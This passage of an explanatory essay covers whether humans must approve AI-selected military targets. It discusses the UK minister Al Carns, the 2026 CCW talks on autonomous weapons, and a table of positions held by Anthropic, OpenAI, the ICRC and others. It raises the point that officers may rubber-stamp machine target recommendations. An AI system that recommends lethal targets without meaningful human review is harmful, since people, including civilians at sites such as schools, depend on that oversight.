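Britain is debating whether a human must always choose the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that defence officials were considering dropping that requirement. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, had told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same restrictions. In.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that he also said this was consistent with government policy.

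He may be right about the policy. The 2022 document requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean approving each target or only switching the weapon on. The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Carns's reason fits none of the four answers because it rests on an adversary's willingness to use a careless weapon, which has no effect on how well a machine can recognise a school.

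International talks have moved slowly. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

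Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations.

Even a binding treaty might not cover decision support, the main use of VLMs. The characterisation of autonomous weapons that Villar quotes leaves it out, as does the usual definition. If the experts keep that wording, a platform that recommends a school as a target would fall outside the treaty as long as an officer has to press a button to approve it.

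### Objections that would lapse

Some of these positions depend on the models' present unreliability and others don't.

| Position | Nearest answer | If models became reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Machine decides where it tests better | The refusal loses its stated ground |
| OpenAI's terms | Person decides | A person remains only where law or policy requires one |
| Horowitz | Machine decides where it tests better, with a person accountable | His doubts about language models lapse, but accountability remains |
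| Villar | Description only, or a person with real knowledge of the scene | Her claim that AI can't infer context lapses, but her objection to empty approvals remains |
| ICRC | Person decides | Its doubts about performance lapse, but its claim about moral agency remains |
| Carns | None | Unchanged, because it depends on adversaries |

Villar's remaining objection could become more important as the models improve, since an officer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look for one. Anthropic's refusal could lose force as they improve. If nobody agrees beforehand on a test and a maximum error rate, the company and the Pentagon can each decide when the models are reliable enough, and a customer that wants the weapon will probably decide sooner.
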